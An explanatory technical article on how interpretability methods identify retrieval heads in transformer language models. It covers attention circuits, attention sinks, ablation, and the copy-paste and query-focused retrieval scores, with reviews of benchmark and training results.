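# How interpretability methods find attention heads that do more than copy tokens

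## How an attention head reads from the context and writes to the answer

Attention heads in a transformer language model carry information from one position in a text to another. When the model answers a question about a long document, the relevant fact may appear many thousands of words before the answer, and attention carries information from that fact to the position where the model produces the answer. According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026), this ability depends on a small subset of heads, called retrieval heads.

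There are several methods for finding these heads, and they pick out different heads. Much of the disagreement arises because the part of a head that selects a position in the text is separate from the part that determines what the head passes on from there. A method that measures only the selection can give a top score to a head that passes on nothing useful.

### Tokens and the residual stream

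A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced most of the terms used below, works with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score, or logit, for the next position. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then emits one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a four-token answer takes four steps.

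The model keeps a vector at each position, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. The attention heads add information from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network adds the result of a computation on that position alone. Because layers only add to the vector, its final value is the sum of the initial encoding and everything the layers wrote. A layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding its negative.

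By the middle of the network, the vector at a position can hold more than the identity of its own token. For example, if a sentence says that Yuki lives next to an opera house, the vector at "house" may encode which opera house it is, which city it is in, and that Yuki lives beside it, because heads in earlier layers could copy the name to that position. Anyone who assumes that each position holds only its visible word will therefore misread attention patterns.

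### One head's computation

At the position where the model is about to produce a token, a head multiplies the residual vector by a learned matrix $W_Q$ to get a query $q$. For each position $j$ up to and including that one, it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at $j$ as it enters the layer. The match between query and key sets the attention weight:

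$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, which causes some odd behaviour described below.

The head then takes the average of the value vectors, weighted by $\alpha_j$, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the size of the residual stream. Since matrix multiplication distributes over sums, the head's output $h$ splits exactly into one piece per position:

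$$h = W_O \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \sum_j o_j, \qquad o_j = \alpha_j W_O v_j$$

The vector $o_j$ is what the head writes from position $j$. Most descriptions of transformers obscure this a little by joining the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result, so we can treat the heads in a layer as independent components that each add their own output to the stream.

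They also named the two halves of the formula. The QK circuit, made of the query and key matrices, determines $\alpha_j$, or where the head reads. The OV circuit, made of the value and output matrices, determines $W_O v_j$, or what the head writes from a position when it attends there. Two heads with identical attention weights on every token of a document can still write entirely different things if their OV circuits differ.

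In small models, the separation between the QK and OV circuits causes errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" and from "at" back to an earlier "keep", and its OV circuit responds to "keep" by raising the logits of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But the OV circuit has no access to the word the head attends from, so the head must also raise "bay" after "keep in" and "mind" after "keep at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they multiplied out the weights of their models. Deeper models have more ways to avoid them, since a head in one layer can change the queries, keys and values of heads in the next.

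### From a write to a logit

Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has an unembedding direction $u_y$, and its logit is the dot product of $u_y$ with the final residual stream at the current position. That stream is a sum, so the logit is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}(y) = u_y \cdot x_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_j u_y \cdot o_j + \sum_{\text{feed-forward}} u_y \cdot m$$

where $x_{\text{start}}$ is the initial encoding and $m$ is the output of a feed-forward network. Real models rescale the final residual stream before taking the dot product. This divides every term by the same number, so if one holds that number at its value from the actual run, the split survives up to a common factor (and any learned gains on individual dimensions can go into $u_y$).

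Picking out a single term gives direct logit attribution, the amount that one head adds to one token's logit from one position:

$$u_y \cdot o_j = \alpha_j \, (u_y \cdot W_O v_j)$$

The first factor is attention. The second is how strongly the head would push toward $y$ if it gave that position all its attention. Consider a made-up head with three positions to choose from, at the moment when the correct next token is "Yuki":

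| Position | Attention weight $\alpha_j$ | Answer-directed write $u_y \cdot W_O v_j$ | Contribution $u_y \cdot o_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker at the start of the text | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "Yuki" | 0.20 | 6 | 1.2 |
| "lives" | 0.10 | −1 | −0.1 |

In total, the head adds 1.17 to the logit for "Yuki". Nearly all of this comes from a position that gets a fifth of the attention, while the position that gets 70% adds only 0.07. The negative number in the last row means that what the head reads from "lives" slightly lowers the answer's logit.

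The direct contribution $u_y \cdot o_j$ includes only what the head adds straight to the output, not what later layers do with the same vector. A head in a middle layer could encode the fact that the relevant person lives beside an opera house, and a later head could turn that into a name. The earlier head's direct contribution to the name might then be zero.

### Copying and induction heads

The simplest useful thing an OV circuit can do is copy, which means that attending to a token raises that same token's logit. Elhage and colleagues studied this in a one-layer model without feed-forward networks, where they could multiply out the OV circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the change in one token's logit per unit of attention to another, and the diagonal gives each token's effect on its own logit. They summarised this large table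 using its eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted group of tokens that raises its own logits. By that measure, 10 of the model's 12 heads were copying. They treated this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits.

It is also not obvious where copying stops. In somewhat larger models, the same researchers often saw heads that carried over a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps a model choose the right pronoun or verb form. It seems fair to call this copying even though no word is repeated.

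An induction head combines a copying OV circuit with a particular way of choosing where to read. It completes the pattern A B … A → B. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text, the head raises the logit of B when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example of a text that reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Continuing this text takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a head that always attends one position back records at the position of "sat" that the preceding token was "cat". In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at the second "cat". This query matches the key at "sat", which now encodes "comes after cat". The head therefore attends to "sat", and its OV circuit copies the token, making "sat" a more likely next word.

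Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, statistics about which words usually follow others can't help. They also argued that the same heads complete looser patterns, in which the earlier pair of tokens only resembles the current token and the one predicted, and that such heads might account for most of a model's ability to predict text better as it sees more of it. Their evidence for this last claim was causal in small attention-only models but mostly correlational in large models.

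### Attention sinks

When an induction head finds no earlier occurrence of the current token, it attends to the first token of the text and has little effect. It can't attend to nothing, because its attention weights must add up to 1, so the surplus goes somewhere harmless, usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called the positions that collect this surplus attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a model with 15 billion parameters and measured 46.7% of all attention on the first token, averaged over the layers, and 83% in one layer.

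The meaning of the first tokens matters little. Xiao and colleagues restricted Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, to attending only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, was 5,158. When the model could attend to the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity fell to 5.40. With line breaks in place of those first four tokens, it was 5.60.

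Sinks also write little to the output. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector has a small norm, then tested whether a sink needs a value by training models with an extra learnable key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the new key, and the models performed about as well as before. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), reports small value outputs at sinks across BERT, ViT, LLaMA and OLMo, which include image and text models. In models that handle several kinds of input, however, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that the value vectors at sinks are small but structured, and act as a shared bias that the head adds to its output at all positions. A sink may therefore influence the model's output, but adding the same bias at every position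 doesn't amount to fetching a fact.

The marker in the first row of the table above behaves like a sink. It contributes only 0.07 to the head's output, but it takes 70% of the attention, which keeps the other weights low. Deleting it makes the softmax redistribute that 70% among the remaining positions. The weight on "Yuki" rises from 0.20 to 0.67, the weight on "lives" rises from 0.10 to 0.33, and the head's total contribution rises from 1.17 to about 3.67. A position can therefore have a large effect on a head's output while writing almost nothing itself. Xiao and colleagues similarly attribute the collapse of Llama-2-13B to the loss of a large part of the softmax denominator.

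One correction that takes little compute is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, as Elhage and colleagues did in their diagrams. This shows how large a vector the head moves from each position, and it makes attention sinks less prominent. It doesn't show the vector's direction, which may be unrelated to the answer even when the vector is large.

Some newer designs avoid much of the problem. Qiu and colleagues added a learned gate that can shut off a head's output when the head has nothing to add, and attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, 69 of the 93 layers replace softmax attention with a linear mechanism that keeps a running memory of fixed size, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). Those layers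 do not compute a softmax row of attention weights over the text, so the formulas above apply without changes only to models or layers with ordinary attention.

### Ablation and activation patching

Attention weights and logit contributions come from observing a model as it runs, but testing whether a head matters requires intervening on it. Ablation does this by disabling a component and measuring how much worse the model performs. The crude way is to set the head's output to zero. Many researchers prefer to replace the output with its average over many texts, because zeroing it can give later layers inputs unlike any in training, and some of the damage then comes from those unusual inputs. Olsson and colleagues ablated single heads more than 50,000 times across 34 transformers and found that, in small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced how much the models benefited from earlier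 text. A small loss after an ablation is harder to interpret than a large one, because the head may have been idle or another head may supply the same information.

Activation patching takes a component's activity from one run and inserts it into another. For example, two copies of a document might differ only in who lives by the opera house, Yuki in one and Mia in the other. A researcher records a head's output while the model answers a question about the Yuki document, then runs the model on the Mia document and replaces only that head's output with the recorded one. If the logit for "Yuki" rises, that head carries information about the name. Patching can isolate what a head conveys, provided the two runs differ only in the thing under study, whereas ablation measures how much the model depends on the head.

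### Needles, haystacks and NoLiMa

Experiments on retrieval need a text in which the answer's position is known. The usual choice is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt released in 2023. The tester inserts a short passage (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long irrelevant text (the haystack), then asks a question that only the needle answers. Varying the needle's depth and the haystack's length shows where a model begins to miss the needle. Researchers studying heads can also add up a head's attention or its writes over the needle and compare them with those over the rest of the text.

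Rizwan and colleagues note that strong models now get nearly everything right on the plain needle test. The test is easy partly because the question tends to repeat the needle's words. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) reports a word-overlap score of 0.905 between question and needle for this test. A model can do well on it by searching for a passage that matches the question and continuing from it, which is close to what an induction head does.

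The NoLiMa benchmark reduces the word overlap between question and needle to 0.069. It has 58 question-needle pairs and runs 7,540 tests at each context length. One needle reads "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" and the answer is Yuki. The two sentences share only the word "to", which doesn't help locate the needle. To connect them, the model has to use a fact from its training, that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden.

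Small open models still do badly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B answers 30.6% of the questions correctly with a context of 4,000 tokens and 4.0% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-7B drops from 36.7% to 17.2% over the same range. On QA-1, another question-answering task in the paper, Qwen3-4B drops only from 85.2% to 75.4% and Qwen2.5-7B from 86.4% to 77.0%. The tasks differ in more than wording, so this is at most weak evidence that wording causes the larger drop on NoLiMa.

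The remedy proposed in that paper is a better clue to where the difficulty lies, because it changes where heads read. It adjusts RoPE, a rotation that encodes position in queries and keys but leaves the values untouched. At 4,000 tokens, this raises Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 56.5%. Changing where heads read was thus enough to recover a good share of the failures, although better reading in early layers also changes what later heads have available to write. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B gains much less, rising from 4.0% to 8.3%.

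NoLiMa removes the overlap in wording between question and needle but keeps the overlap between needle and answer. Every template that Modarressi and colleagues use to build needles contains the answer, a name such as "Yuki". They also exclude any name that already occurs in the haystack, so the model can find the answer only in the needle. Gema and colleagues, who test their logit-contribution score (LOCOS) on NoLiMa, write that the answer may share no wording with the needle, but this is mistaken for these templates. Once some part of the model has connected Dresden with the opera house, an ordinary copying head that attends to "Yuki" can copy the answer.

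A head can also attend to "House" and write in the direction of "Yuki" from there, if earlier layers have already moved the name forward. The model's answer will look the same. The copy-paste score credits a head when the token it attends to most is the token the model generates, so it counts the head that attends to "Yuki" but misses the one that attends to "House".

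## The copy-paste retrieval score

The copy-paste score was the first measure of how much a head retrieves. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model that can repeat a needle must contain heads that copy it from the haystack to the answer, much as induction heads copy the continuation of a repeated pattern. They released the paper in April 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025.

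### Counting copies

The score comes from needle-in-a-haystack tests in which the model always generates the most probable token. A head copies the generated token $w$ from the needle $k$ if two conditions hold:

1. The token $w$ occurs in the needle.
2. The position that gets the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle, and the token at that position is $w$.

The second condition implies the first, so it does all the work. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies over the whole answer, then

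$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

For example, a model might repeat the whole needle "Mia keeps the spare key under the blue flower pot", which is ten tokens if each word counts as one. At nine of the ten steps, the head's largest attention weight falls on the word the model is producing. At the step for "flower", it falls on "blue" instead, so the head's score is 9/10, or 0.9.

If $g_h$ is read literally as a set, the second "the" would not count and the score would be 0.8. Researchers seem to count every occurrence instead. *When Long Helps Short* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, gives an example in which a head scores 13/17, or 0.76, on a 17-word answer. The total of 13 is right only if repeated words count each time.

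### Which heads pass

Wu and colleagues used three combinations of question, needle and haystack. They tested each at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 depths, for a total of 600 tests per model. They checked by hand that the model couldn't answer the questions from memory. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1.

A head can average 0.1 by copying one needle token in ten in every test or by copying the whole needle in one test out of ten, so this threshold isn't quite the same as copying in at least 10% of the tests, which is how they describe it. To tell such heads apart, they also measured how often a head copied at least one token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test, compared with 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Other heads copied only certain phrases, such as "in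 Dolores Park", and later researchers measured this variation token by token.

Across four model families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), only 3 to 6% of heads passed the threshold. Between 45 and 73% never copied anything, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5.

The same heads tended to pass in related models. Llama-2-7B's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of its long-context version, and Qwen1.5-14B's at 0.87 with those of its chat version. The correlation between Mistral-7B and Mixtral, a larger model presumably built from it, was 0.91. So the heads were already there before anyone trained the models on long texts or conversations. Between families, the correlations were all below 0.1, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Even if Llama and Mistral have equally good copying heads, there is no particular reason for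 head 19 in layer 16 to do the same job in both.

### Masking the heads

A high score shows only that a head attends to the right token at the right time. To test whether the model depends on high-scoring heads, Wu and colleagues masked them on a new set of needle tests, starting with the highest scores. In Llama-2-7B-80K, masking the top 20 heads reduced accuracy to 63.6%, while masking 20 random heads left it at 94.7%. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, reduced needle scores to below 50 out of 100 in every model they tested.

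The model made three kinds of error. In incomplete retrieval, it gave only part of the needle, for example recommending Dolores Park but omitting the sandwich. This typically began once the researchers masked heads with scores above 0.4, leaving only weaker heads to retrieve the needle. When they masked more heads, the model often hallucinated an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. In wrong extraction, which also occurred without any masking, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage, and the model repeated something irrelevant.

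During hallucinations, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first tokens of the text, known as attention sinks. Induction heads do the same when they find no match. So an unmasked model might hallucinate because these heads fail, or because something earlier in the network fails to give them anything to match.

Wu and colleagues then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on more ordinary tasks. For extractive question answering, they had GPT-4 write questions and answers from single paragraphs of recent news articles, which Mistral couldn't have memorised. They also tested grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), exam questions (MMLU) and questions that combine several paragraphs (MuSiQue), with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. The table gives accuracy for GSM8K and MMLU, and F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, for extractive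 question answering and MuSiQue.

| Task | No masking | Top 50 masked | Top 100 masked | Random 50 masked | Random 100 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive questions | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MuSiQue, with reasoning | 11.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
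| MMLU, answer only | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |
| MuSiQue, answer only | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 12.5 |

The result is clearest on the extractive questions, where masking retrieval heads lowered F1 scores considerably and masking random heads barely changed them. Wu and colleagues report drops of 9.2% and 23.1%, which match the differences in F1 points between masking retrieval heads and masking the same number of random heads.

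They also concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on retrieval heads, since the model has to keep referring back to the question and to its own earlier steps. When they masked 100 of these heads, the model missed conditions stated in a word problem and invented prices or distances. Results on GSM8K support this, though masking 100 random heads also cut accuracy by more than half, so part of the drop is general damage. The comparison with answer-only prompts is weaker than it looks, because the model got only 2.5% of GSM8K right without writing out its reasoning, which left little room for the score to fall. MMLU is a fairer comparison, and masking the retrieval heads had little effect on the answer-only score there. The MuSiQue results don't fit the conclusion well. Its questions require facts from several paragraphs, yet masking the retrieval heads barely changed the score, perhaps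 because the model was already so bad at the task.

### What the score misses

Only the most attended position counts. The made-up head in the previous section gave 70% of its attention to a marker at the start of the text and 20% to "Yuki". Nearly everything it added to the answer came from "Yuki", but its copy-paste score at that step is zero. If its attention to the marker fell to 10% and its attention to "Yuki" stayed at 20%, it would get full credit for writing the same vector from "Yuki". Since many heads attend mostly to an attention sink by default, this may matter often.

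The token must also match exactly. If the needle contains "sofa" and the model writes "couch", a head that attends to "sofa" gets no credit for that step, however much it helped. Wu and colleagues say that their retrieval heads are active in paraphrasing. In one of their examples, the model was asked to reword a sentence about a lake with healing water. It wrote about a waterfall when 100 retrieval heads were masked, but produced a decent paraphrase when 100 random heads were masked. So heads found through copying can matter for rewording. But the experiment can't reveal heads that help only with rewording, because those heads score zero and so aren't selected for masking.

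Finally, the formula does not include the OV circuit. A head that attends to "Yuki" and writes a vector unrelated to any name scores as well as one that copies the name. The head that attends to "House" and writes toward "Yuki" scores zero.

Gema and colleagues worked out when none of this would matter. They need three assumptions. The head writes roughly the unembedding direction of whatever token it attends to, so that $W_O v_j \approx u_{x_j}$, where $x_j$ here stands for the token at position $j$. The unembedding directions of different tokens are nearly perpendicular. And one position gets far more of the head's attention than any other. The first two assumptions reduce the direct contribution to the logit of the generated token $y$ to

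$$u_y \cdot o_j \approx \begin{cases} \alpha_j \, \lVert u_y \rVert^2 & \text{if } x_j = y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the third assumption, the head contributes appreciably from the needle only when its most attended token is the generated one, which is what the copy-paste score checks. These assumptions are reasonable for a copying head on a plain needle test, and they help explain why such a crude count worked as well as it did. The head that reads "House" and writes "Yuki" violates the first assumption.

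### The ceiling set by needle length

A more mundane problem is that the score divides by the length of the needle, but a model can answer correctly without repeating all of it. Asked where Mia keeps the spare key, a model might reply "under the blue flower pot". That is five of the needle's ten words, so a head that copies all five can score at most 0.5. Similarly, one of Wu and colleagues' own needles is a 20-word sentence about San Francisco whose second half is the answer, "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day".

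The maximum retrieval score depends on how wordy the model's answers are. When a model restates the question before answering, its heads have more tokens to copy than when it answers in a phrase, so equally good heads can get different scores in different models. A fixed threshold of 0.1 then selects more heads in the wordier model.

When answers are short, the highest possible score can fall below the threshold. NoLiMa's needle about the opera house has nine words and two punctuation marks. If each is one token and the model answers only "Yuki", a perfect copying head scores 1/11, or 0.09, and fails. This limit alone should produce low scores when the original formula is applied to NoLiMa, though other factors may also have contributed to the drop that Gema and colleagues report for the top head, from 0.97 on plain needles to 0.03. Dividing by the number of needle tokens in the model's answer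 would remove the limit, but it wouldn't help with paraphrase or the OV circuit.

### Training against a model without its retrieval heads

Despite these gaps, the score is still in use in 2026, mostly because it takes little compute and the heads it finds matter. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used it to improve models. Their method, RetMask, compares a model's normal answers with those it gives when its retrieval heads are disabled, and trains it to prefer the normal ones.

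They first ran Wu and colleagues' detection script with haystacks of up to 5,000 tokens. A threshold of 0.1 picked out 40 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B they lowered it to 0.05, which gave 79. They disabled these heads by setting their part of the output matrix $W_O$ to zero. For each of about 294,000 instructions from a collection of real chatbot conversations, they generated one response $y_w$ with the intact model and one response $y_l$ with the disabled heads. Then they trained the intact model by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

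$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the instruction, $\pi_\theta$ gives probabilities under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives them under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as $y_w$ becomes more likely relative to $y_l$ than it was under the original model.

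The number of heads to disable has to be chosen carefully. With too few disabled, the two responses hardly differ. With more than 60 disabled in Llama-3.1, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell below 10%, and the model is then so damaged that we can learn nothing specific from its responses. With 40 disabled, the errors were more specific. When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Bio-technology, the model shortened the name to "Chengdu" and got the street address wrong.

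To check that the choice of heads mattered, Ma and Okazaki also trained Llama-3.1 with rejected responses from other sources. They tested the results on HELMET, a benchmark of long-context tasks. These are the scores at 128,000 tokens:

| Source of the rejected responses | All tasks | Citing sources | Re-ranking passages | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 46.40 | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 |
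| A smaller model | 47.53 | 4.22 | 13.44 | 33.12 |
| Same model, lower-quality answers | 46.05 | 3.72 | 12.47 | 30.48 |
| Random heads disabled, none of them retrieval heads | 47.19 | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 |
| Random heads disabled | 47.04 | 3.88 | 10.79 | 34.10 |
| Retrieval heads disabled (RetMask) | 48.68 | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 |

RetMask gained 2.28 points overall. Disabling heads that don't retrieve gained 0.79, so roughly a third of the improvement isn't specific to retrieval heads. Neither is the improvement in summarising. Re-ranking is the best evidence that the heads matter, since RetMask raised the re-ranking score by more than four points and every other kind of training lowered it. The score for citing sources rose from 3.09 to 5.25, which Ma and Okazaki emphasise as a 70% relative gain, but the model is still very poor at it.

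Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be noise. But the pattern recurred with instructions from a second collection of conversations, where re-ranking rose to 19.27 and disabling non-retrieval heads again lowered it slightly.

The method's success is a little surprising because the training instructions averaged only 64 tokens. Losing a company's name halfway through a paragraph and losing a fact in a long document seem to reflect the same weakness, and training against the first apparently helps with the second. When Ma and Okazaki remeasured the copy-paste scores, those of the 40 heads they had disabled in Llama-3.1 had risen by 0.051 on average, and those of the other heads by 0.001.

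Other models gained less. Qwen3-8B improved by between 0.45 and 1.35 points depending on the length of the text, and at 128,000 tokens disabling random heads did about as well. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct gained 1.78 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.59 at 64,000. Ma and Okazaki argue that Llama-3.1 gained more because it concentrates its retrieval in fewer heads. In the other models, they say, the remaining heads can fill in for the disabled ones, so the rejected responses aren't bad enough to learn much from. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from four models, and the scores of one, Olmo-3-7B-Think, are hard to compare with the rest because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

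### Retrieval scores during long-context training

Researchers can also use the score to track how a model learns to handle longer texts. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, reported that the retrieval heads a model acquires in fine-tuning predict how well it performs afterwards. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, studied a much larger training run, in which they extended the context of Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens by training it on another 200 billion tokens.

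They gave the model a haystack, a question and an answer that repeated the whole needle, and recorded where each head attended. Supplying the full answer avoided the needle-length ceiling and let them score a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions and might not answer the question on its own.

As training went on, more heads passed the threshold of 0.1 and the average score of the original retrieval heads went up. The top 30 heads stayed mostly the same, with 24 remaining between the start and 20 billion tokens and 28 or 29 remaining between later checkpoints. Wu and colleagues likewise found, in much smaller models, that long-context training mostly strengthens existing heads.

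Liang and colleagues tested whether the scores predicted useful ability by briefly fine-tuning the model at each checkpoint and evaluating it on three long-context benchmarks. They compared the average retrieval score with two other measures. One was accuracy on the plain needle test, which was close to its maximum after 20 billion tokens and stayed at 100% beyond 50 billion. The other was the model's perplexity on the answer to a needle question, which kept falling until about 150 billion. The table shows how each measure correlated with the benchmark scores. Perplexity has negative correlations because lower perplexity is better.

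| Measure | RULER | MRCR | LongBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average retrieval score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Needle accuracy | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Needle perplexity | −0.91 | −0.92 | −0.63 |

Liang and colleagues recommend monitoring training with retrieval scores, which take little compute because the model doesn't have to be fine-tuned first. The correlations with benchmark results look strong, but they come from only six checkpoints, and those for LongBio aren't statistically significant. Benchmark results also improved over much of the run, so almost any quantity that rises with training would correlate with them. Needle perplexity correlated slightly more strongly than the retrieval score with all three benchmarks, and it doesn't require fine-tuning or a record of every head's attention.

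## Scoring heads by attention to relevant passages

A looser test than the copy-paste score measures a head's attention mass on the relevant passage, which is the total attention the head gives to all the words in the passage. A head can score on this test even if it attends to "House" instead of "Yuki", or if it gives 20% of its attention to the passage and most of the rest to an attention sink.

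### The query-focused score

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, introduced a score of this kind, called QRscore. They named the heads that score highest QRHeads. The prompt holds a set of documents followed by a question, and the dataset marks which documents are relevant (the gold documents, $D^*$). For a question $q$ with $|q|$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

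$$\text{QRscore}_h(q) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{t \in q} \; \sum_{d \in D^*} \; \sum_{j \in d} \alpha^h_{t,j}$$

where $\alpha^h_{t,j}$ is the head's attention weight from question token $t$ to document token $j$. For example, a head that gives the gold documents 30% of its attention from half of the question's tokens, and none from the other half, scores 0.15. Zhang and colleagues averaged this over a set of questions and kept the top 16 heads in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, or the top 32 in Llama-3.1-70B.

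The formula doesn't include the answer, so the method needs only a label showing which document is relevant. It therefore works on questions whose answers don't repeat any of the text, such as whether a claim about a book is true.

QRscore also measures attention while the model reads the question, before it generates anything. A head that does nothing at that stage but fetches the name "Yuki" once the answer begins gets a low score. Some evidence suggests that the active heads change between the two stages. *PeekKV* (Go and Park, 2026) ranked heads by their strongest attention to any single position in the context, added up over the whole answer. The same measure had an average rank correlation with that ranking of 0.58 when taken at the last token of the prompt, and 0.77 when taken one step later, at the first generated token. QRscore averages over the whole question and sums over whole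 documents, so these numbers don't apply to it directly, but they suggest that it misses some heads.

### Overlap with copy-paste heads

Zhang and colleagues compared QRHeads with copy-paste heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They identified the QRHeads using 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests whether a chat assistant can recall facts from a long history of conversations. The top 32 heads of each kind had only 8 in common, and the top 64 had 32 in common.

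The model has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated rankings would share about 1 head in the top 32 and 4 in the top 64. The scores clearly measure something in common, and they differ partly in how they order the heads near the top. Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues computed QRscore on three separate samples of 128 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, any two of the lists shared at least 51 of their top 64 heads.

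Disabling the top 32 QRHeads made the model fail almost completely on the plain needle test, while disabling the top 32 copy-paste heads did much less damage. This is surprising because the copy-paste heads were selected using needle tests and the QRHeads using chat histories. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling 16 QRHeads also did more harm than disabling 16 copy-paste heads, but the gap narrowed with 32 of each disabled.

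One possible explanation is that several heads can copy a word once the model has found the passage, so the model can still copy without some of them, but fewer heads can find the passage. The experiment can't confirm this because disabling a head removes it at every position, so the damage could occur while the model is processing the documents, the question or the answer.

### Ranking passages with the selected heads

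QRHeads can also find the relevant passages in a long text. To rank the passages, Zhang and colleagues averaged the QRHeads' attention from the question to each passage. Some passages attract attention whatever the question is, so they subtracted the attention each passage received when they replaced the question with "N/A". They then gave the model only the top-ranked passages and asked the question again.

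The method was tested on LongMemEval, where each history has about 115,000 tokens, and on CLIPPER, where the model checks claims against whole books averaging 90,000 tokens. Both tests used heads found with 70 LongMemEval questions, which were left out of the test set. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with the top five passages from LongMemEval or the top three chapters from CLIPPER. Recall is the percentage of relevant passages that the method found.

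| How the passages were chosen | LongMemEval recall | LongMemEval accuracy | CLIPPER recall | CLIPPER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 57.5 | 48.8 | 74.6 | 37.9 |
| Stella (a separate retrieval model) | 63.9 | 50.9 | 83.3 | 38.8 |
| Attention of all heads | 78.2 | 58.4 | 89.9 | 43.8 |
| Attention of 16 QRHeads | 85.6 | 59.5 | 93.7 | 46.5 |

Zhang and colleagues report that this improved accuracy by more than 10% on both tests compared with giving the model the full text. Much of the benefit comes from using attention, even without selecting heads. Selecting heads raised recall on LongMemEval by another 7.4 points but accuracy by only 1.1. Selection helped far more in Llama-3.1-70B, where using QRHeads instead of all heads raised recall from 45.6% to 77.5% and accuracy from 43.0% to 64.2%.

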